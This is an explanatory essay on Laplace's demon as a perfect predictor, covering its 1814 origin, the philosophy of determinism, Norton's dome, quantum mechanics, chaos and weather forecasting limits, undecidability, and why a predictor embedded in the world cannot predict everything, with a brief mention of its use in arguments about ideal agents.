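# Laplace's demon as a perfect predictor and as adviser to an ideal agent

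## What Laplace's demon is and how it entered arguments about ideal agents

Laplace's demon is an imagined being that knows the complete present state of the universe and all the laws of nature, and computes from them everything that has happened or will happen. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in 1814 in a popular book on probability. He called it "an intelligence", and later writers named it a "demon". Philosophers have mostly used it to discuss whether the future is already settled, and what that would mean for free will. Some more recent authors treat it as the limiting case of a good forecaster, and ask what an agent could achieve by acting on its forecasts.

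### The passage of 1814

Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902) grew out of a lecture that he gave in 1795 at the École Normale in Paris. In it he sets out, without formulas, results that he had recently published in a technical treatise. The second chapter begins with a claim about events in general. Every event, however trivial, follows from the laws of nature as necessarily as the revolutions of the sun do, and people who put an event down to chance, or to some purpose behind it, merely show that they do not know its causes. Laplace concludes that the present state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it. Then he brings in the being, and grants it three things:

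- knowledge, at one instant, of all the forces at work in nature;
- knowledge, at the same instant, of where everything in the universe is;
- an intellect vast enough to submit all of this to mathematical analysis.

Laplace's demon would describe the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom with a single formula, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". It needs data from only one instant, with no record of history, because it can compute backwards as well as forwards in time.

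Taken literally, the list is one item short. Suppose someone photographs a ball ten metres above the ground. The picture shows where the ball is, and gravity is no mystery, yet nobody can tell from the picture where the ball will be a second later. If it was at rest, it will have fallen to about 5.1 metres; if it was rising at five metres per second, it will be at about 10.1. In classical mechanics, the physics of Newton and his successors, the force on a body fixes its acceleration, and the equation of motion

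m · d²r/dt² = F(r)

Predicting motion with Newton's second law (mass times acceleration equals the force at position r) requires two starting values for each body, a position and a velocity. The *state* of a system is a full description of it at one moment, which in classical mechanics means the position and velocity of every particle. Laplace mentions only the "respective situation" of things, and modern restatements usually add the velocities without comment.

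### Why a book on probability opens with a being that needs none

Laplace begins his book about uncertainty with a mind for which nothing is uncertain, to contrast it with the human mind. He thinks human beings have come nearest to it in astronomy, and his example is a comet whose long tail spread terror through Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley later recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as the same body and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would shift the date. Laplace is plainly proud of this, but he still calls it a "feeble idea" of the intelligence he describes, from which the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed".

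Most of nature is much harder to predict than comets. Laplace says that a single molecule of air follows a path just as strictly regulated as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between the two lies in human ignorance. He uses probability to deal with that ignorance. Probability, he says, is relative partly to what people do not know and partly to what they do, and he illustrates this with three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white ones. He asks how probable it is that a ball drawn from C will be black.

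A person who knows nothing more should answer one third. A person who has learnt that A holds white balls should answer one half, and a person who has learnt that both A and B hold white balls can be certain. The contents of the urns are the same in all three cases. Laplace's intelligence would have known the colour all along, so it would not have needed a probability. In the essay's closing lines, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Laplace's Demon* reprints, Laplace writes that the theory of probability makes up for "the ignorance and the weakness of the human mind".

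The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued most strongly for this reading. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) matched each of the three abilities Laplace gives the demon to a problem that any real predictor faces. The modelling problem is that people work with simplified models rather than the true laws. The data problem is that they are missing almost all the data almost all the time. The computation problem is that even with a perfect model and full data, the number of steps may grow exponentially. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, Lawrence (2026) calls the demon "a straw man" and suspects that Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* helped to spread the mistaken idea that the demon was Laplace's point. Laplace's real point, that ignorance makes probability necessary, comes within two pages, in the sentence about the molecule of air. Lawrence calls this ignorance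 "Laplace's gremlin".

Lawrence is right about the purpose of the passage, but "straw man" goes too far if it suggests that Laplace set up the demon as a view to refute. Laplace was serious about determinism, which he states in his own voice before introducing the intelligence and repeats afterwards. But he denied that humans could ever be in the demon's position, and anyone who cites him as predicting that humans would achieve total prediction leaves out that half of the paragraph.

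### Where Laplace's determinism came from

*Determinism* is the claim that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time allow only one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* expresses the same idea by saying that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws, necessitate every event. Laplace did not use the word "determinism", since it took on its present meaning only after him.

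Marij van Strien (2014) argues in *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics* that Laplace was not stating a fact about mechanics, as the usual account holds. On that account, the equations of motion for any mechanical system have exactly one solution for given starting positions and velocities, so anyone who can solve them knows the future. Her best evidence is that Laplace had no theorem to support this in 1814. Augustin-Louis Cauchy began to work out when a differential equation has a unique solution only in the 1820s, and Rudolf Lipschitz gave a sharper condition in 1876. Laplace even knew that some differential equations have more than one solution, because he had written about them in 1772. He may have had a hunch that such cases never arise in nature, but van Strien asks where that hunch would have come from.

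The missing velocities support the same conclusion, since a mathematician summarising a result about equations of motion would be unlikely to forget half of the starting data. They are weaker evidence than the dates, because the essay was written for a general audience and Laplace may have used "situation" loosely.

Just before the famous lines, Laplace states the principle that a thing cannot come into existence without a cause that produces it. He calls this the *principle of sufficient reason*, a name that goes back to the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Laplace applies it even to the will. If a person acted in one of two exactly similar situations and did nothing in the other, the choice would be an effect without a cause, which he rules out. Leibniz's principle was broader. He held that there is always a reason why things are so and not otherwise, and his reasons could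 include purposes. Laplace keeps only the producing cause. He also takes a cause to come immediately before its effect, so that the whole state of the universe now produces the whole state at the next instant. Van Strien observes that perfect foresight requires two more assumptions, which Laplace leaves unstated: that a given cause can have only one effect, and that a mind could know how causes and effects connect.

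Van Strien finds a second principle behind this, the *law of continuity*, according to which nature makes no leaps and a thing passes from one state to another only through all the states in between. Several eighteenth-century writers derived it from sufficient reason, including Johann Bernoulli in 1727, and the derivation also appears in a 1754 article in Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*. They argued roughly that if a body could jump straight from rest into motion, nothing in its state of rest would explain why it took up this motion and not another, so the jump would have no sufficient reason. If there are no such jumps, each state develops continuously from earlier ones, and a mind that knew one state completely could in principle trace the sequence of states as far as it liked.

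Continuity also makes it reasonable to describe nature with differential equations, which relate quantities to their rates of change. Van Strien therefore does not entirely separate Laplace's philosophy from his physics. She holds that his determinism and his confidence in the equations had a common source. But in 1814 Laplace names sufficient reason and does not mention continuity. Van Strien takes the principle of continuity from the people around him, especially the mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, so this part of her case is a reconstruction, though a persuasive one.

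Others had imagined such an intelligence before Laplace. In 1702 Leibniz wrote that if the world consisted of a finite number of atoms obeying mechanical laws, a powerful enough finite mind could predict with certainty everything that would happen in a given period. He did not think the world was like that, so he reserved complete foresight for an infinite mind. The Jesuit natural philosopher Roger Boscovich gave a version in 1758. In 1768 Condorcet described an intelligence that knows the state of all phenomena at one instant and the laws that govern matter, and he expressly made its knowledge depend on the law of continuity. Laplace had almost certainly read Condorcet. In 1770 the Baron d'Holbach imagined a geometer who could show that every molecule in a whirlwind of dust moves exactly as it must. Laplace first described his intelligence in a lecture of 1773, printed in 1776. It grasps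 "all the relations between the beings of this universe" and works out their positions and motions at any other time. He does not yet mention mathematical analysis.

Scholars still disagree about which principles underlie Boscovich's and Laplace's determinism. Boscovich declared the principle of sufficient reason wholly false, mainly because he thought it took away God's freedom. The historian Boris Kožnjak therefore argues that Boscovich's determinism rests on continuity. Haro Almansa (2025), in *Fundamentos filosóficos del determinismo de R.G. Boscovich*, argues that it rests on sufficient reason, even though Boscovich rejected that principle. On Laplace, he agrees with van Strien that the determinism did not come from Newton's laws, which Laplace interpreted in light of a view about causes he already held.

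Laplace described what perfect foresight would require in a world where each state fixes the next. This was not a result of physics, so later arguments that use the demon can't treat it as one. Whether the actual world is like that is a separate question, and even in classical mechanics the answer is less clear than the subject's reputation suggests.

### Determinism, predictability and the place of the predictor

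Laplace moves directly from the claim that each state causes the next to the claim that an intelligence could foresee everything. Others have gone further and equated determinism with predictability. Karl Popper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, defined determinism in terms of predictability in *The Open Universe* (1982). The two are better kept separate, because determinism is a claim about the world alone and would be true or false even in a universe without minds. Predictability is the ability of some predictor to work out the future in advance, so it depends on the predictor as well as the world. Some mechanical processes are so unstable that the smallest error in the starting data soon ruins the forecast. Such a process can be deterministic even though no human scientist can predict it.

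Laplace distinguished what is predictable in principle from what people can predict in practice, and he attributed the whole difference to human weakness. He did not consider that what is predictable in principle might depend on the predictor's position.

An *outside predictor* is not part of the world it predicts. It has the complete state of that world, and its calculations do not disturb the particles whose motions it is working out. An *embedded predictor* is part of the world it predicts, as every scientist and computer is. The state it has to know includes its own memory, and the events it is predicting go on happening while it calculates. If it announces a forecast, the announcement has effects that the forecast should have included. Determinism guarantees perfect foresight for an outside predictor that has everything Laplace granted, including velocities, but not for an embedded predictor,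 however clever.

Laplace never says where his intelligence stands, and he did not need to, because it only observes. Nobody in his essay asks it questions or acts on its answers. Where it stands becomes a pressing question once someone wants to use the demon's knowledge to get something done, which is how the demon entered the theory of ideal agents.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom introduced the name *orthogonality thesis* for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Stuart Armstrong defended a somewhat narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). One of his arguments imagines a Laplace's demon outside the universe that advises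 an obedient agent inside it.

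## What the demon must know and compute

Armstrong's demon stands outside the universe, so it avoids the problems faced by a predictor inside the universe it predicts. It still needs laws that fix a single future, exact knowledge of one state, and enough computing power to work out from that state what happens at the moment its questioner cares about. Since 1814, physicists and mathematicians have found problems with all three requirements. Some of these problems would stop even a being of unlimited power, while the others show only that nobody could build the demon.

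### When a state has only one future

In *Strong Determinism*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (2022) calls a theory deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey its laws and agree at one time agree at all times. If we draw each possible history as a line through the space of all states, no two lines cross. Chen adds that this definition excludes some worlds only because we expect laws to be simple. With no limit on complexity, an endless list of everything that happens could pass for a law, and every world would count as deterministic.

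For laws in the form of differential equations, the condition that Lipschitz published in 1876 guarantees a single future. Write x for the complete state, and write the law as

dx/dt = f(x)

The condition requires a fixed number L such that, for any two states x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

In words, nearly equal states must have nearly equal rates of change. Now suppose two histories both obey the law, and let D be the distance between their states. D can grow no faster than L times its current size, so after a time t it is at most D(0) · e^(Lt), where D(0) is the distance at the start. Two histories that start in the same state have D(0) = 0, so the distance between them stays at zero and they never separate. (The same inequality leaves room for a tiny starting distance to grow enormously, which is where the trouble with data begins.)

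### A mass at rest that may or may not move

Newton's second law puts no restriction on how the force varies from place to place. Some forces therefore break Lipschitz's condition. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Dome*, describes a very simple one. A point mass of one unit sits on a frictionless dome, at a distance r from the top, measured along the surface. The surface there lies (2/3g) · r^(3/2) below the top, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With that shape, gravity pulls the mass outwards along the surface with a force of exactly √r, and Newton's second law becomes

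d²r/dt² = √r

Put the mass at rest at the very top. The force there is zero, so the mass can stay where it is for ever, and r = 0 solves the equation. But there are other solutions. Pick any time T you like, and let

r(t) = 0 until T, and r(t) = (t − T)⁴/144 after T

Differentiating the second expression once gives a velocity of (t − T)³/36, and differentiating it again gives an acceleration of (t − T)²/12. This equals the square root of (t − T)⁴/144, so the equation holds. At T, the position, velocity and acceleration are zero in both expressions, so none of them jumps where the two pieces meet. One unit of time after T, the mass is 1/144 of a unit from the top, and after two units of time it is 1/9 of a unit away.

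A demon that knew this state and these laws exactly could not tell whether the mass would move within a minute or sit there for a thousand years, and it could not give odds either. Every departure time fits the equation equally well, but the demon cannot give every one-second interval the same probability, because there are infinitely many intervals. If the shared probability is above zero, the total exceeds one, and if it is zero, the mass never leaves. A constant rate of decay, like that of a radioactive atom, would give probabilities that add up to one, but it needs an average waiting time, and Norton points out that nothing in the set-up supplies one.

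*A Note on Norton's Dome* (2018) stresses that the Lipschitz condition fails at a single point, the top of the dome. At r = 0.01 the force is 0.1, ten times the distance from the top. At r = 0.0001 it is 0.01, a hundred times the distance. The ratio grows without limit as r shrinks, so no number L can bound it. Other shapes have the same defect. *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (2020) presents a family of mounds that the philosopher David Malament worked out and that includes Norton's dome.

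Norton also makes the motion seem less strange by considering it in reverse. A mass that slides up from the rim at exactly the right speed comes to a halt at the top and can rest there. Newtonian mechanics also permits the reverse of this motion, in which the mass rests at the top for a while and then slides down. The argument fails for a hemisphere, because there the mass would take an infinite time to reach the top.

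In a later article, also called *The Dome* (2008), Norton replies to several versions of a common first objection, that something so odd cannot be proper Newtonian physics. The philosopher Alexandre Korolev had suggested that physicists always took a Lipschitz condition for granted. Norton answers that the condition guarantees a single future but may be stricter than necessary, so adding it to Newton's laws could rule out systems that nobody objects to. He concedes that no one could build the dome, since quantum mechanics forbids putting a mass exactly at a point and exactly at rest, but his claim is about what Newton's theory implies.

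Chen and Kuo (2026) narrow that claim in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* by replacing the point mass with a rigid sphere of radius ρ. The sphere's centre follows a gentler curve than the surface beneath it. When the centre has moved a small distance q, it has dropped by only about q²/2ρ, and its speed is about √(g/ρ) · q. Because the speed is proportional to the distance, each tenfold increase in distance takes the same time. Reaching any visible distance from zero would take infinitely many of these increases, so a sphere at rest at the top never leaves it. This holds for every radius above zero, and Chen and Kuo extend it to some bodies of other shapes.

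The dome therefore doesn't threaten determinism in a world made of solid balls, but it still threatens the claim that Newton's laws alone fix the future. There are also other examples that the sphere result doesn't cover. Norton's article mentions the "space invaders", systems of particles that rush in from infinitely far away with unbounded speed. A demon that listed every particle in the universe a moment earlier would have missed them. The dome would not have worried Laplace, because his principle of sufficient reason forbids the mass from leaving at T rather than a second later without a cause. But determinism then depends on that principle, as van Strien argues, and a demon that has only Newton's three laws cannot appeal to it.

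### What quantum mechanics changes

In quantum mechanics the state of a system is its *wave function*, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each result of a measurement. Between measurements the wave function changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation, which is deterministic. A measurement produces one result, and textbook quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of the possible results.

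An atom has a one-half chance of decaying in the next hour, and a counter clicks if it does. Schrödinger's equation, applied to the atom and counter together, yields a combination of a click and silence. But people always observe one or the other. Interpretations of quantum mechanics explain this discrepancy in different ways, and what the demon must know and compute is different under each.

Collapse theories change Schrödinger's equation by adding random events in which the combination turns into one of its parts. The laws then do not determine the future, and "one half" is the best answer anybody could give. Bohmian mechanics keeps the equation and adds particles that always have definite positions and are guided by the wave function. The future is then fixed, and a demon that knew the exact positions could predict the minute of the click.

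Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation adds nothing to the wave function and its equation. Both results occur, in separate branches of one universal wave function. Vastola (2020) observes in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe*, an essay on what a physical demon could know, that Laplace's determinism survives intact here, since anyone who knows the wave function at one time and can solve the equation knows it at every time. The demon would know all the branches and their weights, but it could not tell a person which result they will see, because that person will have successors who see each.

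Chen extends the Everettian picture with a simple law that fixes the initial quantum state of the universe. The resulting theory permits exactly one history, so the demon could deduce all of it from the laws, without any data. The only remaining uncertainty would be about where in that history the questioner is.

Quantum mechanics has not refuted determinism, although people often say it has. Everettian and Bohmian theories are both deterministic and, as usually formulated, make the same experimental predictions as the textbook theory. But because of quantum mechanics, we can no longer assume determinism without argument.

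Suppose the collapse theorists are right and the demon can offer only probabilities. It can no longer predict perfectly, yet it can still rank actions. For each action a, multiply the value v of each outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up:

expected value of a = Σ P(o | a) · v(o)

Suppose a shipper wants to get as many crates of medicine as possible to an island. The northern route delivers 60 crates for certain. The southern route delivers 100 with probability 0.7 and none with probability 0.3, for an expected 70 crates, so the demon recommends it. Three times in ten, the shipper will deliver nothing and wish they had gone north. No better adviser could have prevented this if the laws of nature really leave the outcome open.

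In a deterministic world, the demon would know in advance which southern voyages fail and would send those shipments north, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88 crates per voyage. Without this foresight, which chance rules out, the shipper averages at least 18 fewer crates, since no fixed choice of route can average more than 70.

Norton's dome would be worse for an adviser than quantum chance. If a shipment's outcome depended on when the mass slid off, the demon would have no probabilities with which to calculate and compare expected results.

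### Exact data and the growth of small errors

Now grant the demon deterministic laws, and suppose its knowledge of the present is very slightly off. In many systems, including most collections of interacting particles, a small error grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. An error that starts at δ₀ has grown after a time t to

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast neighbouring histories separate. Systems with a positive λ whose histories stay within bounds are *chaotic*. If Δ is the largest error the user will put up with, the forecast stops being useful when δ(t) reaches Δ. Solving for that time gives the horizon:

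T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast's length depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so even much better measurement extends it only a little. If errors double every two days, then λ = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day, and a tenfold more accurate measurement extends the forecast by ln 10 / λ, or about 6.6 days. A measurement a million times more accurate adds about 40 days. Adding a year would require a measurement about 10^55 times more accurate.

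Chaos does not set a final limit, however. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy extends the forecast horizon by another 6.6 days, so for any future date, some finite accuracy is enough. Weather forecasters face a horizon because their initial data contain errors, but Laplace's demon knows the initial state exactly (δ₀ = 0) and so has none.

Vastola explains that in quantum mechanics, an error in the wave function of the universe would stay the same size forever, because Schrödinger's equation is linear. This helps only a predictor that can be given the wave function. A predictor inside the universe has to make measurements, and each one disturbs what it measures, which can strongly affect the results of later measurements.

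### A horizon that better measurement may not move

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz thought the atmosphere might be harder to predict than ordinary chaos implies. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he studied a mathematical model of a fluid with whirls of many sizes, from weather systems down to small eddies. He found that motions of each size could be predicted only for a limited time, which was about an hour for those the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for those the size of a weather system, and a few weeks for the largest.

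The reason is that errors in small whirls double faster than errors in large ones, and then spread upwards. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an error in whirls ten kilometres wide takes one day to ruin the forecast that matters. If a forecaster measures those whirls perfectly and errs only about whirls five kilometres wide, the error takes an extra half day to spread up to the larger ones. Confining the error to whirls 2.5 kilometres wide adds another quarter of a day. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never reaches two days however fine the instruments. In ordinary chaos, each improvement in measurement by a given factor would add the same amount of time.

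Lorenz's flow resembles Norton's dome in that the rate of error growth increases without limit as the whirls get smaller, much as the ratio of force to distance on the dome increases without limit near the top. The puzzle, as Palmer (2024) describes it in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, is that the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid motion, are deterministic, yet it seems that no reduction in the initial uncertainty can extend a forecast past a fixed date.

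It was still an open question whether the equations have this property when Palmer, Andreas Döring and Gregory Seregin reviewed it in *The real butterfly effect* (2014). They thought the evidence supported a weaker version, in which the effect appears for errors that are small compared with the weather but large compared with the scales at which viscosity smooths the air. Below those scales, the series in the example would stop.

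Lorenz's model has had critics. The main complaint, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while stressing results for an energy distribution that does not suit it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested that errors in the large features may often spoil regional forecasts before errors in the smallest features have time to spread to larger scales.

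### Weather models that learn from data

Since at least 2023, researchers have used machine-learned weather models to study the limit. These models learn from about forty years of reconstructed weather maps how today's map turns into tomorrow's, instead of solving the equations of fluid motion. They run fast enough to allow experiments that used to take too much computing time.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, asked whether GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, could forecast well for longer than two weeks if given the right starting map. They ran a forecast from the standard map and compared it with the weather that followed. Then they calculated how each number in the starting map had contributed to the error, adjusted the map slightly, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this process hundreds of times for each of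 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020.

The adjusted starting conditions cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from normal weather, and kept some detectable skill to 33 days. They cite an earlier estimate that cutting present starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

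Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least a month. But they used the weather that followed to adjust the starting maps, so nobody could have made these maps at the time. The adjustments may also cancel GraphCast's own mistakes without bringing the maps any closer to the true state of the air. To test for this, they ran a different model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from the same maps. At four days its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So the adjusted maps contain some real correction, but much of the gain seems specific to GraphCast.

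Another reason for caution is that GraphCast, like most models of its kind, does not show the very fast early growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, traced this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They separately ran the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, small errors began to grow much faster, as in physics-based models, and the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

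The one-hour version also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, so its own errors may account for part of that fall. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. The network trained on full detail reproduced the true system's error growth most closely, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on the least detail. Their explanation is that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without picking up the errors those small motions produce.

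They also trained models to run backwards and predict past weather from present weather. One gave useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Laplace treated the two directions alike, which is correct for particles under Newton's laws. But a fluid loses motion to friction. A program that steps the fluid equations backwards has to undo that loss, which makes even its smallest errors grow very rapidly.

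Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four newer models that produce a spread of possible forecasts with the European weather centre's physics-based system, using 50 five-day forecasts from each, starting on 26 June 2021. In all four models the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. The models were weaker at reproducing the fast initial growth of these differences at small scales. However, at wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, three of the models began with almost as much spread as they could ever have, so fast growth was possible only in the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, and it did not occur there. This evidence is thin because it comes from one starting date and one informative model, but it is consistent with the Pangu-Weather experiment.

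Lorenz's limit has not been refuted, but nobody has proved that it holds for real air. The learned models forecast well partly because they simulate a smoother atmosphere than the real one, so they are poorly suited to measuring how unpredictable the real one is. The dispute doesn't affect an outside predictor as long as the equations give each exact state a single future, because such a predictor has no initial error to grow at any scale.

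### Questions that no amount of stepping will answer

Even with deterministic laws and perfect data, the demon still has to compute the result. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that some simple deterministic systems, such as a particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces, are unpredictable even with exact data.

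Moore designed motion that simulates a *Turing machine*, a mathematical model of a computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules for what the head writes and which way it moves. Turing machines can calculate anything that ordinary programs can.

We can represent the machine as a moving point by writing its tape as two numbers. If the symbols from the head rightwards are 3, 1 and 4, we store them as y = 0.314. If the symbols to the left, nearest first, are 2 and 7, we store them as x = 0.27. When the head moves one place to the right, the 3 joins the symbols on the left, so y becomes 0.14 and x becomes 0.327. If the rules also change the 3 to a 5, x becomes 0.527 instead. Each step of the machine is now simple arithmetic that moves the point (x, y) within a square, stretching the square in one direction and squeezing it in the other. Moore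 then showed how a smoothly moving particle could carry out the same steps.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine will ever stop. If some region of the square stands for "stopped", a general method for telling whether a point will ever enter a given region would also tell whether any given machine will ever stop. So no such method exists, and the question of whether a point will ever enter a given region is *undecidable*.

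The arithmetic also shows how this differs from chaos. Each move to the right multiplies an error in y by ten, so a person who knows y to six digits can follow the point for at least six steps before running out of known symbols. This limit is due to chaos, and a person who knows more digits can predict further ahead. But even a demon that knows every digit has no general method for working out whether the point will ever behave in a given way.

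Finding where the point will be after a million steps is a different task. The demon carries out the steps and reads off the answer, and this always finishes, whatever the machine would have done later. For differential equations that meet Lipschitz's condition, with forces and starting values that a computer can calculate, a program can likewise find the state at a given date to any accuracy requested. Moore's result still allows Laplace's demon to give the state of the world on any named day, however remote, but it rules out a general method for answering questions about an unlimited future, such as whether a dam will ever fail. An adviser can usually ask about the next thousand years instead, unless the goal has no end date.

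Even this restriction would not apply to a being that could complete infinitely many steps, since it could watch the whole future and see whether the point ever entered the region. Laplace spoke only of an intellect "vast enough" for the analysis, and did not say whether it had to be infinite.

### How much the universe could compute

Moore's argument leaves out speed and memory. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated the physical limits on both. A physical system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second, and the number of distinguishable states it can take limits how many bits it can store. Lloyd applied both limits to everything in the observable universe over its whole history. Vastola quotes the result as roughly 10^120 operations on 10^120 bits. The memory figure includes the gravitational field, and without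 it Lloyd's estimate is about 10^90 bits.

One can also read the same number, about 10^120, as the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce every event since the Big Bang. A computer inside the universe would have only part of the universe's energy and time, so it could not simulate the whole universe as fast as events happen, let alone faster. Vastola concludes that a prediction has no practical value if the event happens before the computation finishes. He also doubts that a cleverer method would help much, because in almost all relevant cases there is no quicker way to find the future state than to carry out the computation.

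Lloyd's estimate rules out an exact simulation of the whole universe by anything made of the same matter, but it still allows a great deal of useful prediction. Clairaut calculated the date of a comet's return without tracking the molecules in its tail, and any real predictor has to work the same way, with a simplified model of a small part of the world.

The estimate also doesn't apply to a predictor outside our universe. It counts the energy and time available in our universe, but 10^120 is finite, and a being elsewhere could have as much of both as the story requires. That being would need more memory to predict Laplace's classical world than Lloyd's quantum one. The exact position of a classical particle generally has infinitely many decimal places, so even one particle would fill any finite memory.

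### Obstacles to the idea and obstacles to building it

Because the demon is imaginary, an objection to it must apply even to an outside predictor with perfect data and unlimited computing power. The fact that nobody could make such a predictor is not an objection.

| Obstacle | Outside predictor | Embedded predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that allow several futures without probabilities, as on Norton's dome | Cannot predict or give odds | The same |
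| Laws with irreducible chance | Gives exact probabilities and can rank actions | Can give only estimates of them |
| Chaos | No effect | Each better measurement buys a little more time |
| Lorenz's limit, if it holds | No effect if each exact state has one future | Better measurement soon buys almost nothing |
| Undecidable questions about an unlimited future | No general answer in finitely many steps | The same |
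| Finite computing capacity | No effect | Cannot simulate the whole universe |

The idea of the demon can fail outright only if the laws of nature don't determine the future. If this is because they involve chance, the demon is no longer a perfect predictor but is still the best possible adviser, which is all Armstrong's argument requires. Undecidability limits which questions the demon can answer. Chaos and computing limits, the most common objections to Laplace, rule out only building the demon.

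An embedded predictor also has a problem that extra hardware cannot solve. Someone can build a machine that receives the prediction of its own output and does the opposite. David Wolpert has proved theorems that extend this difficulty to any device that is part of the world it predicts.

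## Why a predictor inside the world cannot predict everything

Philosophers usually describe a *contrary device*, a machine built to falsify predictions of its own output, as a box with a red lamp and a green lamp. Someone types in a prediction of which lamp will flash next, and the box flashes the other one. Building one takes little more than connecting a switch to two bulbs.

### A box that no announcement gets right

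Let p be the prediction that goes into the box, and f(p) the colour that the box then flashes:

f(green) = red

f(red) = green

The prediction p is right only if f(p) = p, where f(p) is the colour the box flashes when the prediction is p. Neither possible prediction works, because "green" makes the box flash red and "red" makes it flash green. This is true whether the predictor chose p by tossing a coin or by calculating the path of every particle since the Big Bang.

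Yet the box is fully deterministic. A bystander who sees "green" go in knows that red will follow. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, invites anyone who doubts this to imagine a short computer program that reads a 0 or a 1 and prints the other digit. (Many systems react to predictions less perversely, and an announced prediction about them can come true.)

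Suppose that Laplace's demon is an embedded predictor and has to type its prediction into the box. Determinism seems to guarantee that a being with complete knowledge will be right, but the circuit guarantees that it will be wrong. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*. The demon could refuse to answer, or the box could break, but either way the demon would not have given a working box a correct prediction.

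Chaos doesn't explain the failure. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a designer can make the box tolerate small errors, for instance by having the green lamp light whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor with slightly inaccurate data could then foresee everything relevant about the lever and would still fail.

### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

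Karl Popper published an early form of the argument in 1950. His predictor, as Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, is a machine that knows all the laws of physics, can carry out any calculation, and belongs to the system it has to predict. Popper saw a physical obstacle and a logical one. The physical obstacle is that once the predicted system gets information about the predictor, the system's behaviour depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor has to predict itself. Popper's argument for the logical obstacle drew on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements.

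Popper went too far in concluding that classical physics is itself indeterministic, since the two-lamp box makes every announced prediction false while following deterministic laws. Takács defends Popper by using "scientific determinism" for a stronger claim, which includes the possibility of predicting every event from within the world. The argument refutes that claim but not determinism in the ordinary sense.

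In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, applied a similar idea to human choices, without assuming that anyone wants to defy a prediction. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of a woman's brain and works out that she will order tea. If she comes to believe the prediction, her brain changes, because a belief has some physical basis, and the description is no longer accurate. The scientist can allow for this and prepare a second description that would be accurate if she believed it. But that description is inaccurate if she doesn't believe it, so she would not be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that, even if her brain is deterministic, there is no complete prediction of her choice that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject.

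In 1965, Michael Scriven described a person or robot that sets out to defy prediction. In one version, this avoider has the same data and computing power as the predictor. It repeats the predictor's calculation, so nobody has to reveal the prediction to it, and then does the opposite.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven assumes both the predictor and the avoider can finish computing in time. If neither has a shortcut, the avoider must run through the predictor's calculation before acting, so the avoider has to finish after the predictor. But the predictor must work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's run through the predictor's calculation, so the predictor has to finish after the avoider. Each might succeed if it had enough time and the other's time were limited. It doesn't follow that both can succeed together, and if either runs out of time,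 there is no contradiction.

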